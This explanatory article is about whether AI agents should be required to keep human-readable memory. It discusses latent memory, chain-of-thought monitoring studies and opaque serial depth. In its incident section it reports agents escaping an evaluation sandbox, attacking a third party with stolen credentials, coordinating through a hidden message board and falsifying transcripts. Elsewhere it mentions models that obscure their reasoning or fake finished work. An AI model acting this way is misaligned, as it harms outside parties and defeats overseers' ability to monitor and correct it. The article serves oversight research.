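# Requiring human-readable memory in AI agents, and what it costs

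## How AI agents store what they have done

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a folder or running a test. The software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. One job can take hundreds of steps and last several days, so the agent has to keep a record of what it has done between steps and between sessions. Most agents store this record as text memory, which is words, code or structured text that a person can read. Others store it as vectors (lists of numbers) that only a model can use, which researchers call latent memory.

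If an agent's memory is readable, a developer, customer or investigator can check it when the agent goes wrong. Latent memory can save computation and may preserve detail that a written note would lose. A rule requiring readable memory therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. Both depend on which stored state the rule covers, since a working agent usually has several kinds at once.

### An agent at work on a bug

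*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it re-reads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A similar agent might be asked to find out why a payroll program sometimes pays people twice.

On Monday a developer types in the complaint. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's message. A tokenizer converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio depends on the model. Anthropic puts a million tokens at about 750,000 words for its older Claude models and about 555,000 for the tokenizer it introduced with Claude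 Opus 4.7. The model replies one token at a time, here with a request to search the code for the function that issues payments. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

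The model keeps no record of its own between these queries. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore re-sends the whole conversation each time, including the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result. On Monday morning the agent's memory is this growing transcript, which the developer can scroll through.

The transcript can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, which must also hold the reply. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, but log files and test output fill it quickly. A model's accuracy and recall also get worse as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot", so there is reason to trim the transcript well before it reaches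 the limit.

### What the model computes from the transcript

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer then adjusts that vector based on the tokens before it. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state for the word "twice" in the developer's complaint represents the word and also reflects that the complaint is about payments.

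Layers exchange information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. From each token's hidden state, the layer computes three further vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *t*, the layer then takes a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to that point:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

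Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The better the query at position *t* matches the key at position *i*, the more the value at position *i* contributes to the result. A key works roughly like an address, and the value like the content stored there.

Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can compute these once and store them in the KV cache. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes two stages in handling a request. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole input and builds the cache. In the output stage, it generates new tokens, reading the cache and adding to it for each one.

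When the harness sends its second request on Monday, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the first request, the model needs to process only the search result at the end. Engineers call this prefix caching. It fails when something early in the prompt changes, because every later key and value came from hidden states that depended on the changed tokens. A harness can cause this by listing its tools in a different order, a bug that Bolin reports in an early version of Codex.

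OpenAI's prompt cache stores the key and value numbers, not the tokens, according to its documentation. Providers keep these caches for a short time because a full cache for a single document can take up gigabytes (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HeadMem*). OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models, and Anthropic offers lifetimes of five minutes or an hour (*Prompt caching*). If the cache expires while the developer is at lunch, the agent forgets nothing, but its next reply takes longer because the model has to process the transcript again.

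### From Monday afternoon to Friday

By Monday afternoon the transcript is close to the limit, so the harness compacts it by having the model write a summary, which replaces the history. The summary might include the findings that duplicate payments happen on only one night of the year and that locking the payments table did not help. It leaves out most of the test output and partly explored ideas, and the agent can no longer consult them unless the harness has saved the old transcript.

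A readable summary can still be incomplete. Du warns of "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rarely mentioned details. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and a week's history passes through at least three rounds of summary. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round but be gone by the third. The example is not a measurement, but it matches problems reported in deployed assistants.

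Before a session ends, the agent also writes notes to files. Anthropic describes coding agents that pass written artifacts from one session to the next, and AI Engineer (2026) lists the artifacts in one such design: a feature list, a progress file, a setup script and a repository containing the code's history. The agent starts the next session with an empty transcript and reads these files first. The developer can also read and correct them. If the progress file identifies the wrong function as the source of a bug, changing that one line is enough to redirect the agent.

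On Wednesday the agent searches a database of the company's past incidents. The database holds an embedding for each report, a vector computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness computes an embedding for "employees paid twice", finds the closest stored vectors and copies the matching reports into the prompt. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists text snippets and structured summaries as typical of what retrieval gives the model. A database full of vectors can still be text memory, because the vectors serve only as an index. A person can read every report the agent received, but the vectors contain no written explanation of why the search ranked one report above another.

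On Thursday the harness could instead run the week's transcript through a trained compressor that turns it into, say, fifty vectors, and then feed those vectors to the model before the day's prompt. The model can use them much as it would use a written briefing, but a person who opens the file sees only numbers.

By Friday the agent has found the cause of the payroll bug. The payment job runs at 1:30 a.m., a time that occurs twice on the night the clocks go back. The company might then train the model further on this repair and many others. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Hu and colleagues call this parametric memory, and it has no entry for the bug that anyone could look up or delete. Updating it requires retraining, which is expensive and can erase older knowledge, so they consider it better suited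 to general knowledge of a field than to the details of one job.

### Where latent memory comes from

Hu and colleagues define latent memory as memory carried implicitly in a model's internal representations, such as the KV cache, hidden states and embeddings. It is not stored in human-readable tokens or a dedicated set of parameters, and they classify it by origin.

An auxiliary model or module can *generate* the memory. The compressor in the Thursday example does this by reading a long document and producing a few summary vectors for the main model. The vectors are compact, but the compressor needs training and may lose or distort information, and errors can build up if the agent keeps reading and rewriting the same memory.

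An agent can also reuse what the model has already computed. For example, it might save the KV cache from reading the payroll code on Monday and load it on Tuesday instead of processing the files again. The main advantage is that nothing is lost. The drawback is the cache's size, which grows with every token.

A system can instead *transform* an existing cache into something smaller, for example by deleting the entries for tokens that have received little attention. Most such methods discard those entries permanently, according to *IndexMem* (2026), which proposes folding them into a small, fixed-size memory. *SD-Cache* (2026) pools the whole cache into a fixed number of slots. Hu and colleagues warn that compressed states can be harder to interpret or verify than a cache reused unchanged.

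The boundaries between these categories are unclear, so a rule that used only the term "latent memory" would leave two cases open to argument. The first is Titans, a system with a small memory network. Hu and colleagues count it as latent memory, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, count it as parametric because the network changes its own weights while in use. The second is the KV cache. Hu and colleagues treat most engineering of the cache as part of the model's internals and outside agent memory proper, but they accept cache compression as short-term agent memory when it preserves information over the course of a task.

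### Whether the source text still exists

Monday's KV cache and Thursday's fifty vectors are both latent memory that a person can't read, but they create very different problems for an overseer.

The KV cache is the result of a fixed computation on the transcript, so anyone with the transcript and the model can reproduce it, apart from small rounding differences. The transcript still exists, and an investigator who reads it has read everything that went into the cache. If the harness instead deletes a week's transcript after turning it into fifty vectors, investigators have no text to read or to check the vectors against. On Friday the agent may act on something it picked up on Tuesday, and no one will be able to find the passage it came from.

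The two cases differ in whether someone kept the source text, which doesn't depend on the file format. If the harness had archived the transcript, Thursday's vectors would be far less troubling, though not quite as harmless as an ordinary cache, because a reader could see everything that might have gone into them but not which parts survived the compression. Some latent designs cannot work without the text. HeadMem (Ma and colleagues) stores compressed keys only to choose which passages of the original the model should read again. Other vectors never had a written counterpart. For example, MemGen (Yang and colleagues) creates vectors in the middle of a model's reasoning and inserts them straight back into it.

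Some Anthropic customers have a zero-data-retention arrangement, so the company does not store their prompts or the model's outputs. While a cache lasts, Anthropic holds the key and value numbers and cryptographic hashes, and the customer's harness holds the transcript. An inspector who looked only at Anthropic's servers would wrongly conclude that the source text was gone.

### Encrypted text and vectors

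People also call encrypted text "unreadable", but that is a separate matter. When Codex queries a model, the response can include the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and as an encrypted block that the developer cannot read. Codex sends the block back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Bolin notes that for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data.

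Encryption of this kind restricts who can read the text. The provider can read it, and a contract, a court or a regulator could oblige the provider to show it to someone else. Disclosing Thursday's vectors would not make them legible. Even the company that built the model, with access to every weight and every number in the vectors, would have to infer what they mean by training a decoder or by watching how the agent behaves with and without them.

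An agent's memory can be both encrypted and stored as numbers instead of text. For example, OpenAI may store cached keys and values in encrypted form, and decrypting them yields more numbers. Outsiders can't tell whether an encrypted field contains sentences or vectors, so they can't tell which is in the encrypted item that OpenAI returns when it compacts a Codex session.

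## What readable memory is meant to achieve, and who has proposed it

Whether someone needs to be able to read an agent's memory depends on what they want to do. In the payroll case, the company's security staff want to stop the agent before it pays anyone twice. If it does, an auditor wants to find out why. The developer has noticed that the progress file lists the wrong function as the cause of the bug and wants to change that line. A regulator may not care about the payroll bug, but may want assurance that agents cannot develop long plans in a form nobody could read.

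| Purpose | What has to be readable | Who needs access | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misbehaviour in progress | The reasoning and notes behind the next action | The developer's or operator's monitor, usually another model | Within minutes |
| Reconstructing an incident | A full history that the agent could not alter | Investigators, including outsiders | Weeks or months later |
| Correcting or deleting what the agent believes | The individual memory, with permission to change it | The user, or the person whom the memory concerns | Between sessions |
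| Limiting long unseen planning | Whatever carries the result of one stretch of computation into the next | Someone who can confirm how the system works | Before deployment |

A format can serve one of these purposes and fail another. OpenAI could run a monitor on Codex's encrypted reasoning, but the developer at the payroll company can't check or correct anything in it. People need write access to correct a memory, but an auditor needs a history that nobody has rewritten. The limit on unseen planning comes from the system's design, so it would hold even if no one opened the files.

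### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, made a proposal that deals directly with stored memory. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is concerned with episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in. For a person, this is remembering a trip to Paris, as opposed to knowing that Paris is the capital of France. The four principles are:

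- Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

One of the risks behind these principles is lasting deception, which requires memory because the agent has to keep track of what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad, which DeChant treats as a crude memory. The scratchpad's readable format did not prevent the deception, but it did leave something for a monitor to read.

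An agent may also remember things its user would rather it forgot. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on another, or a government could search agents' memories for signs of political organising. No one can know before deployment which memories an agent will collect or how it will reuse them. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. When later asked to bake cookies, the robot tries to do the same, without understanding that it needs permission to enter the neighbour's flat. An agent could also learn from experience when safety audits happen and what they contain, and use that knowledge to evade them.

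DeChant argues that memories should be *interpretable* because people cannot watch everything an agent does and will have to rely on its records. They can be interpretable "either directly or indirectly". Text, images and video are directly interpretable, but DeChant expects complete records in those formats to be too large to search and use. Compressed memories would be acceptable if they could reliably be used to produce accurate summaries and answer questions such as "what was different this time?" This principle is weaker than a rule that memory must be text, since Thursday's fifty vectors would satisfy it if someone built a decoder that people had good reason to trust.

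The arguments for letting users *add and delete* memories are partly about privacy and trade secrets, and partly about control. If agents use past episodes to plan, whoever chooses the episodes influences the plans. A user could insert a record of a bad outcome as a warning, or give a whole fleet of agents the same memories so that they behave alike. DeChant also points out that an agent's own history is unusually easy to keep from it, because an agent with internet access can look up most facts that its developers left out of training, but not its own past actions.

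Deletion is practical only if memories are *detachable*. Removing a memory that is spread through a model's weights requires "machine unlearning", a set of techniques that DeChant describes as not yet consistently reliable. The simplest detachable design is a separate database from which the agent retrieves records. DeChant concedes that separation might limit what agents can do, since human memories are spread across many regions of the brain and people may benefit from that. A file of vectors would be partly detachable, because the payroll company could delete all fifty vectors at once but could not delete a single employee's name from them.

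The ban on *editing by the agent* is meant to keep the record accurate. If an agent's reward depends on performance that it reports from memory, it could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant acknowledges some tension between the ban and users' right to edit. The ban conflicts more sharply with ordinary practice. Taken literally, it would forbid compaction and the payroll agent's updates to its progress file. A workable version would let the agent revise its working notes while the harness keeps an archive that the agent can't change.

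DeChant wrote in January 2025 that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed models, and left open how much the principles would reduce an agent's usefulness. DeChant also noted that a record detailed enough for monitoring threatens the privacy of everyone the agent deals with.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The argument about unseen planning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as text before it answers or acts. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use this text as working memory, because of the direction in which information moves through the model.

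Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of the token at position *t* after layer *ℓ*. Each layer computes it from the outputs of the layer below, at that position and earlier ones:

$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\,h_2^{(\ell-1)},\,\ldots,\,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

A calculation that builds on an earlier result must therefore happen at least one layer higher, so a model with *L* layers can do at most *L* such steps in a row before reaching the top. There the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one. That token enters the bottom layer at the next position, where the chain can continue. Tokens are the only route from the upper layers back to the lower ones, so in a model with 100 layers, a chain of 1,000 dependent steps has to pass through text at least nine times.

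An ordinary KV cache does not get around this. The keys and values stored for one layer feed only into the same layer at later positions, so information read from the cache still moves up through the layers. Loading Monday's cache on Tuesday therefore doesn't lengthen the chain of hidden steps the model can run.

The architecture guarantees that something passes through the text, but not that people can understand it. So far people can, because current models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their usual senses. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud on a hard task from a model's *propensity* to do so when the task doesn't require it. A monitor that relies on propensity can still catch misbehaviour, but it could miss it in a model that had learned not to write down its reasoning.

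Some newer architectures feed vectors back into the model in place of tokens. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Their warning is about reasoning, but it also applies to memory. Suppose the payroll agent ended each session by saving fifty vectors from its upper layers and began the next by feeding them into its lowest layer. Information could then pass from the upper layers back to the lowest without being written as text, and each session could extend this chain of computation. Over a month, the agent could develop a plan that never had to appear in a sentence, even while its tool calls remained readable. Researchers have defined a formal measure of the length of such chains, opaque serial depth, which helps in deciding which kinds of stored state a rule should cover.

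Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more within their layers. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Training could also cause the text to drift away from legible English, or a model that knows about the monitor could deliberately disguise its reasoning.

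They ask frontier developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability (how well overseers can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what they can observe), to publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and to weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They do not ask for a ban on latent reasoning, but a developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. They would also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in a model's alignment.

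Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but public exposure would also give developers a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, and that reasoning might reveal less. This is a problem for a rule meant to serve both monitoring and users' rights.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In December 2025 Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which presents a set of evaluations of the kind Korbak and colleagues had asked for. The paper stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a monitor that cannot read French gets no help from reasoning in French. The reasoning has to reveal the property being monitored, but it doesn't have to be a faithful account of the model's computation.

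Their 13 evaluations are of three types. An *intervention* evaluation changes the prompt, such as by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. A *process* evaluation uses maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and checks whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. An *outcome-property* evaluation uses situations in which the result shows what the agent did. For instance, if a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes every test, the agent must have cheated.

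The score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues chose this measure over accuracy because models misbehave at different rates, and accuracy would shift with those rates even if the monitor were equally good.

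Interventions need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. Let *X* = 1 when the hint is present and *Y* = 1 when the answer matches it. The smallest share of matching answers that the hint must have caused is

$$R=\frac{P(Y=1\mid X=1)-P(Y=1\mid X=0)}{P(Y=1\mid X=1)}$$

In one worked example, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. *R* is then 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, and a monitor that flags at least that share of the answers matching the hint gets the maximum sensitivity score. But the example is constructed so that the hint causes about 94% of those answers. The monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get the maximum score, so these scores can overstate a monitor's sensitivity.

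In most tests, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. It saw either the agent's actions (tool calls, tool responses and final answer), only the chain of thought, or everything. Its performance was "middling" with actions alone, significantly better with only the chain of thought, and generally best with everything. Guan and colleagues describe the action-only result as a baseline for how well monitoring would work if models stopped reasoning in text, which makes it the most useful comparison for anyone considering a readability rule.

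Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could often replace a larger model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one running at higher effort. The smaller model would be as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more compute. Follow-up questions also helped when the monitor could see the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

The evaluations detected a model that OpenAI had deliberately trained to obscure its reasoning. Some of that reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". But when the training penalised only certain topics, the damage showed up in just one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer that ran only a few could easily miss it. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in two large training runs, although monitorability dipped partway through one of them.

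One exception was tasks where the tools failed and the agent only had to pretend it had finished. Monitors missed real lies on these tasks, probably because such lies require no written reasoning. Another was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored lowest of the tested models when the monitor read its chain of thought but relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own agents.

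Others have since used the public part of the suite. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash in monitorability on the process tasks and on a science quiz with an encoded hint. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found similar monitorability in Google's ordinary Gemma and a version that generates text by diffusion, so an unfamiliar architecture is not necessarily harder to monitor. However, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property dataset, so the two models' monitorability could not be compared there.

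### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared package manager, and used it to trade stolen credentials and ways of breaking into systems.

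OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

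This is OpenAI's judgement of its own system after the event. The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, and OpenAI reviewed old runs with a monitor it had improved using hindsight. Readable text may not deserve all the credit, either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that first runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token. It then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

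People had also missed earlier signs, and the readable evidence was of little use until it reached someone who could stop the run. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July security response didn't know the board existed. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

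The agents' records were much more useful in the investigation afterwards. Staff from METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal answers. That motive would have been hard to establish from a log of network requests.

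The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, which is what DeChant's ban on editing is meant to prevent. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which an agent ran one command but made the record show another. In one test the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI's technical report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents had altered the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. The agents made little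 effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

### From reasoning text to stored memory

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning that a model writes just before it acts, and a memory file is a different kind of text. Korbak and colleagues trust a reasoning model's chain of thought partly because training does not directly reward it for looking good. Training does reward ordinary outputs for looking good, and the same may be true of notes that an agent writes for a user or a colleague. Notes are also short, and Guan and colleagues found that shorter reasoning was harder to monitor. A monitor given only the payroll agent's progress file would probably do worse than one given its full reasoning, even if every line in the file were true.

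One of OpenAI's evaluations gives a model memory in the form of stored notes about a user, with or without a detail such as gender, and asks for advice on subjects such as personal finance. The monitor has to work out whether that detail changed the advice. It can see from the notes what information the model had, but it needs the model's reasoning to tell whether the model used that information.

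None of the three monitor views isolates stored memory, but Guan and colleagues designed the evaluations to work with any kind of observation. A developer could give a monitor the agent's memory files and measure how much they help. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers another starting point by scoring reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A progress file could be legible but have poor coverage, and testing for such gaps is a large part of checking whether a readable memory is accurate.

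The incident gives more direct evidence about stored text. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication during training often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as memory for itself and other agents came across it. Anyone with access could have read those notes. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it wiped the message board without understanding what it was for. This did not stop the agents, which had a new board running by July 8.

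None of these studies compares an agent with text memory to one with latent memory under the same monitor. The gap between the action-only and full views measures the loss of *reasoning* text, so it probably overstates what a developer would lose by making only the stored memory latent. If the payroll agent loaded fifty vectors on Friday but still reasoned in words, a monitor could read its conclusion that the payment job runs twice when the clocks go back. But an auditor trying to find out which of Tuesday's log files led to that conclusion might have nothing to read.

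## Deciding which stored state must be readable

A rule requiring readable memory needs to distinguish harmless unreadable state from the kind that defeats the rule's purpose. By the end of a week, a payroll agent may have left behind a transcript, a KV cache, a progress file, an index of embeddings, fifty memory vectors and a retrained model. Requiring readable text for all of them would outlaw ordinary prefix caching, but exempting anything called a cache would let an agent carry a month of history as numbers that people can't read.

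The most developed test is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through an interpretable step. It works well for limiting long unseen planning, which is one purpose of readable memory, but badly for the other purposes.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind try to make precise the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. They use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer involves more sequential computation than a plain linear one.

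A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that work side by side add nothing, so a sum of 1,000 numbers has a depth of only ten: pairs of numbers are added at the same time, then pairs of totals, and so on. For a network that computes a function *f*, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

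$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C\text{ computes }f}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\text{length}(P)$$

Here *C* ranges over circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, and *P* ranges over the paths through each circuit. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could compute any function and make every network look shallow.

The next step is to mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens a model reads and writes. Let *I* be the set of marked points, and let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes the point *u* from the marked points just before it. Then

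$$\text{opaque serial depth}=\max_{u\in I}\text{Depth}(f_u)$$

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model (26 layers) to 11,662 for the largest (62 layers). The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight to the bound.

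A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model reasons by feeding its final hidden state back in as the next input, and nobody can interpret those states, its depth is roughly the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. A memory that persists between queries adds no depth if people can interpret it. But if the model can read stored activation vectors, process them further and write the results back, its depth has no bound in terms of layers, width or length of text. Counting every write to the memory would give a bound, but probably one too high to reassure anyone.

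The bound on a model's depth depends on which points the analyst marks as interpretable, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* shows. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds, passing both the draft tokens and a set of vectors from one round to the next. If the vectors count as opaque, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they count as interpretable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. Google's researchers argue for the lower figure because the model did equally well on benchmarks when they cut each vector down to its eight most likely tokens. The higher figure also assumes 48 rounds of revision, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16. Even so, if a regulator capped depth at, say, twice that of an ordinary model, DiffusionGemma would pass or fail depending on whether its vectors counted as interpretable.

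### Redwood's stricter version

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research try to let an assessor make that judgement before training starts, based on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. They count a point in the computation as interpretable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", a term they define with four conditions.

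*Pretraining must have taught the model to produce things people understand at that point.* Code, JSON, images and audio all qualify. Thursday's fifty vectors don't qualify, because the compressor only learned to produce numbers that help the main model.

*Its range of outputs must not expand.* Almost every token must have a meaning that it acquired in pretraining or was assigned, such as a marker for the end of a passage. A technique called abstract chain of thought fails this condition because it gives the model extra tokens with no particular relationship to human language, which a log could record but nobody could read.

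*The tokens must remain the same kind of data.* Developers may not alter the model so that it treats words as a code for something else. Suppose a developer converts a model's activations to a block of text at the end of each step, then converts the text back and feeds the result into the next step. If the conversion loses nothing, the system is equivalent to one that passes the activations directly, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque even though every step seems to end in prose.

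*Training must not send gradients back through the point.* Training normally works out how each number inside a model affected the result and adjusts the weights to match. Choosing a token interrupts this process, so training cannot directly reshape the tokens to suit later layers. COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, feeds the hidden state back into the first layer without this interruption. It also breaks the condition on outputs. Sheffield and colleagues think the gradient condition is probably redundant, but they state it separately because breaking it is an especially likely way for a representation to become unreadable.

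The two groups disagree about some designs. Several recent systems pass forward a blend of likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as interpretable, since it still consists of tokens and training has not changed. Redwood would not, because the model was not pretrained on such blends. Redwood also counts DiffusionGemma as deep despite Google's evidence, and predicts that methods for interpreting vectors will work less well as models grow.

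The Redwood test is also lenient about legibility, since reasoning that drifts into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as natural-language-rooted. Sheffield and colleagues chose this on purpose, because no one can tell before training whether a model will stay legible, and requiring clean English would push developers to train the reasoning to look clean. But if a rule about memory copied the test, a progress file could pass and still be useless to the developer who opens it.

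Redwood's circuits also use more powerful gates, so its figures come out lower. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, it gives

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

Using a more detailed count, Redwood calculates that the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954, compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of 4,490. A rule that set a numerical limit would therefore have to specify how to calculate depth. Redwood suggests that developers report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

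### Fifty steps with a 36-layer model

According to Sheffield and colleagues, an agent has the same depth as a single pass through its model when it stores its memories in text, compacts its history into a written summary or sends written messages to other agents. If it stores opaque memories and reads them later, the longest chain of such memories determines its depth. The same is true of a group of agents that exchange vectors.

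Suppose the payroll agent runs on a model with 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and that it takes 50 steps in a context window of 32,768 tokens. Redwood's formula gives 36 × (48 + 15 + 17), or 2,880, for one pass. Suppose also that each layer caches 2,048 numbers per token for keys and values together, and that the transcript is 10,000 tokens long. The harness could pass three different things from one step to the next:

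| Passed between steps | Longest opaque chain | Depth by Redwood's formula | Unreadable numbers passed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 36 layers | 2,880 | None |
| The final hidden state | 1,800 layers | 144,000 | 4,096 |
| The KV cache | 36 layers | About 2,880 | About 737 million |

The chain restarts at every token when an agent reasons in text, while a hidden state joins all 50 steps into one chain of 50 × 36 layers. On Redwood's measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so this modest agent would be more than eight times as deep as any such model.

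The chain stays 36 layers long with a KV cache, because each layer reads only what the same layer stored. By the formula, expanding the context window to a million tokens would add only five per layer, or about 6%.

Measured by depth, 4,096 numbers are therefore fifty times worse than the 737 million in the cache. This ranking is right if the concern is a long plan that never appears in words, because planning takes many dependent steps and the cache doesn't supply them, but it is wrong for most other purposes. For example, the cache could carry every salary the agent read on Monday to another agent that shouldn't see them, and no message would record the transfer. An auditor would want to know about it, and an employee might want the data deleted, however shallow the computation.

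In Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Sheffield and colleagues warn that agents could communicate in worrying ways by sharing parts of their KV caches, with only a slight rise in depth. They suggest tracking a second quantity alongside depth, the total computation in any group of models that interact without text. This total would rise sharply if many agents began to share caches. But a single ordinary agent with a full context window already does a great deal of unread computation, so they see the second measure mainly as a way to catch very large increases. An auditor could not use it to find out what any of the agents had stored.

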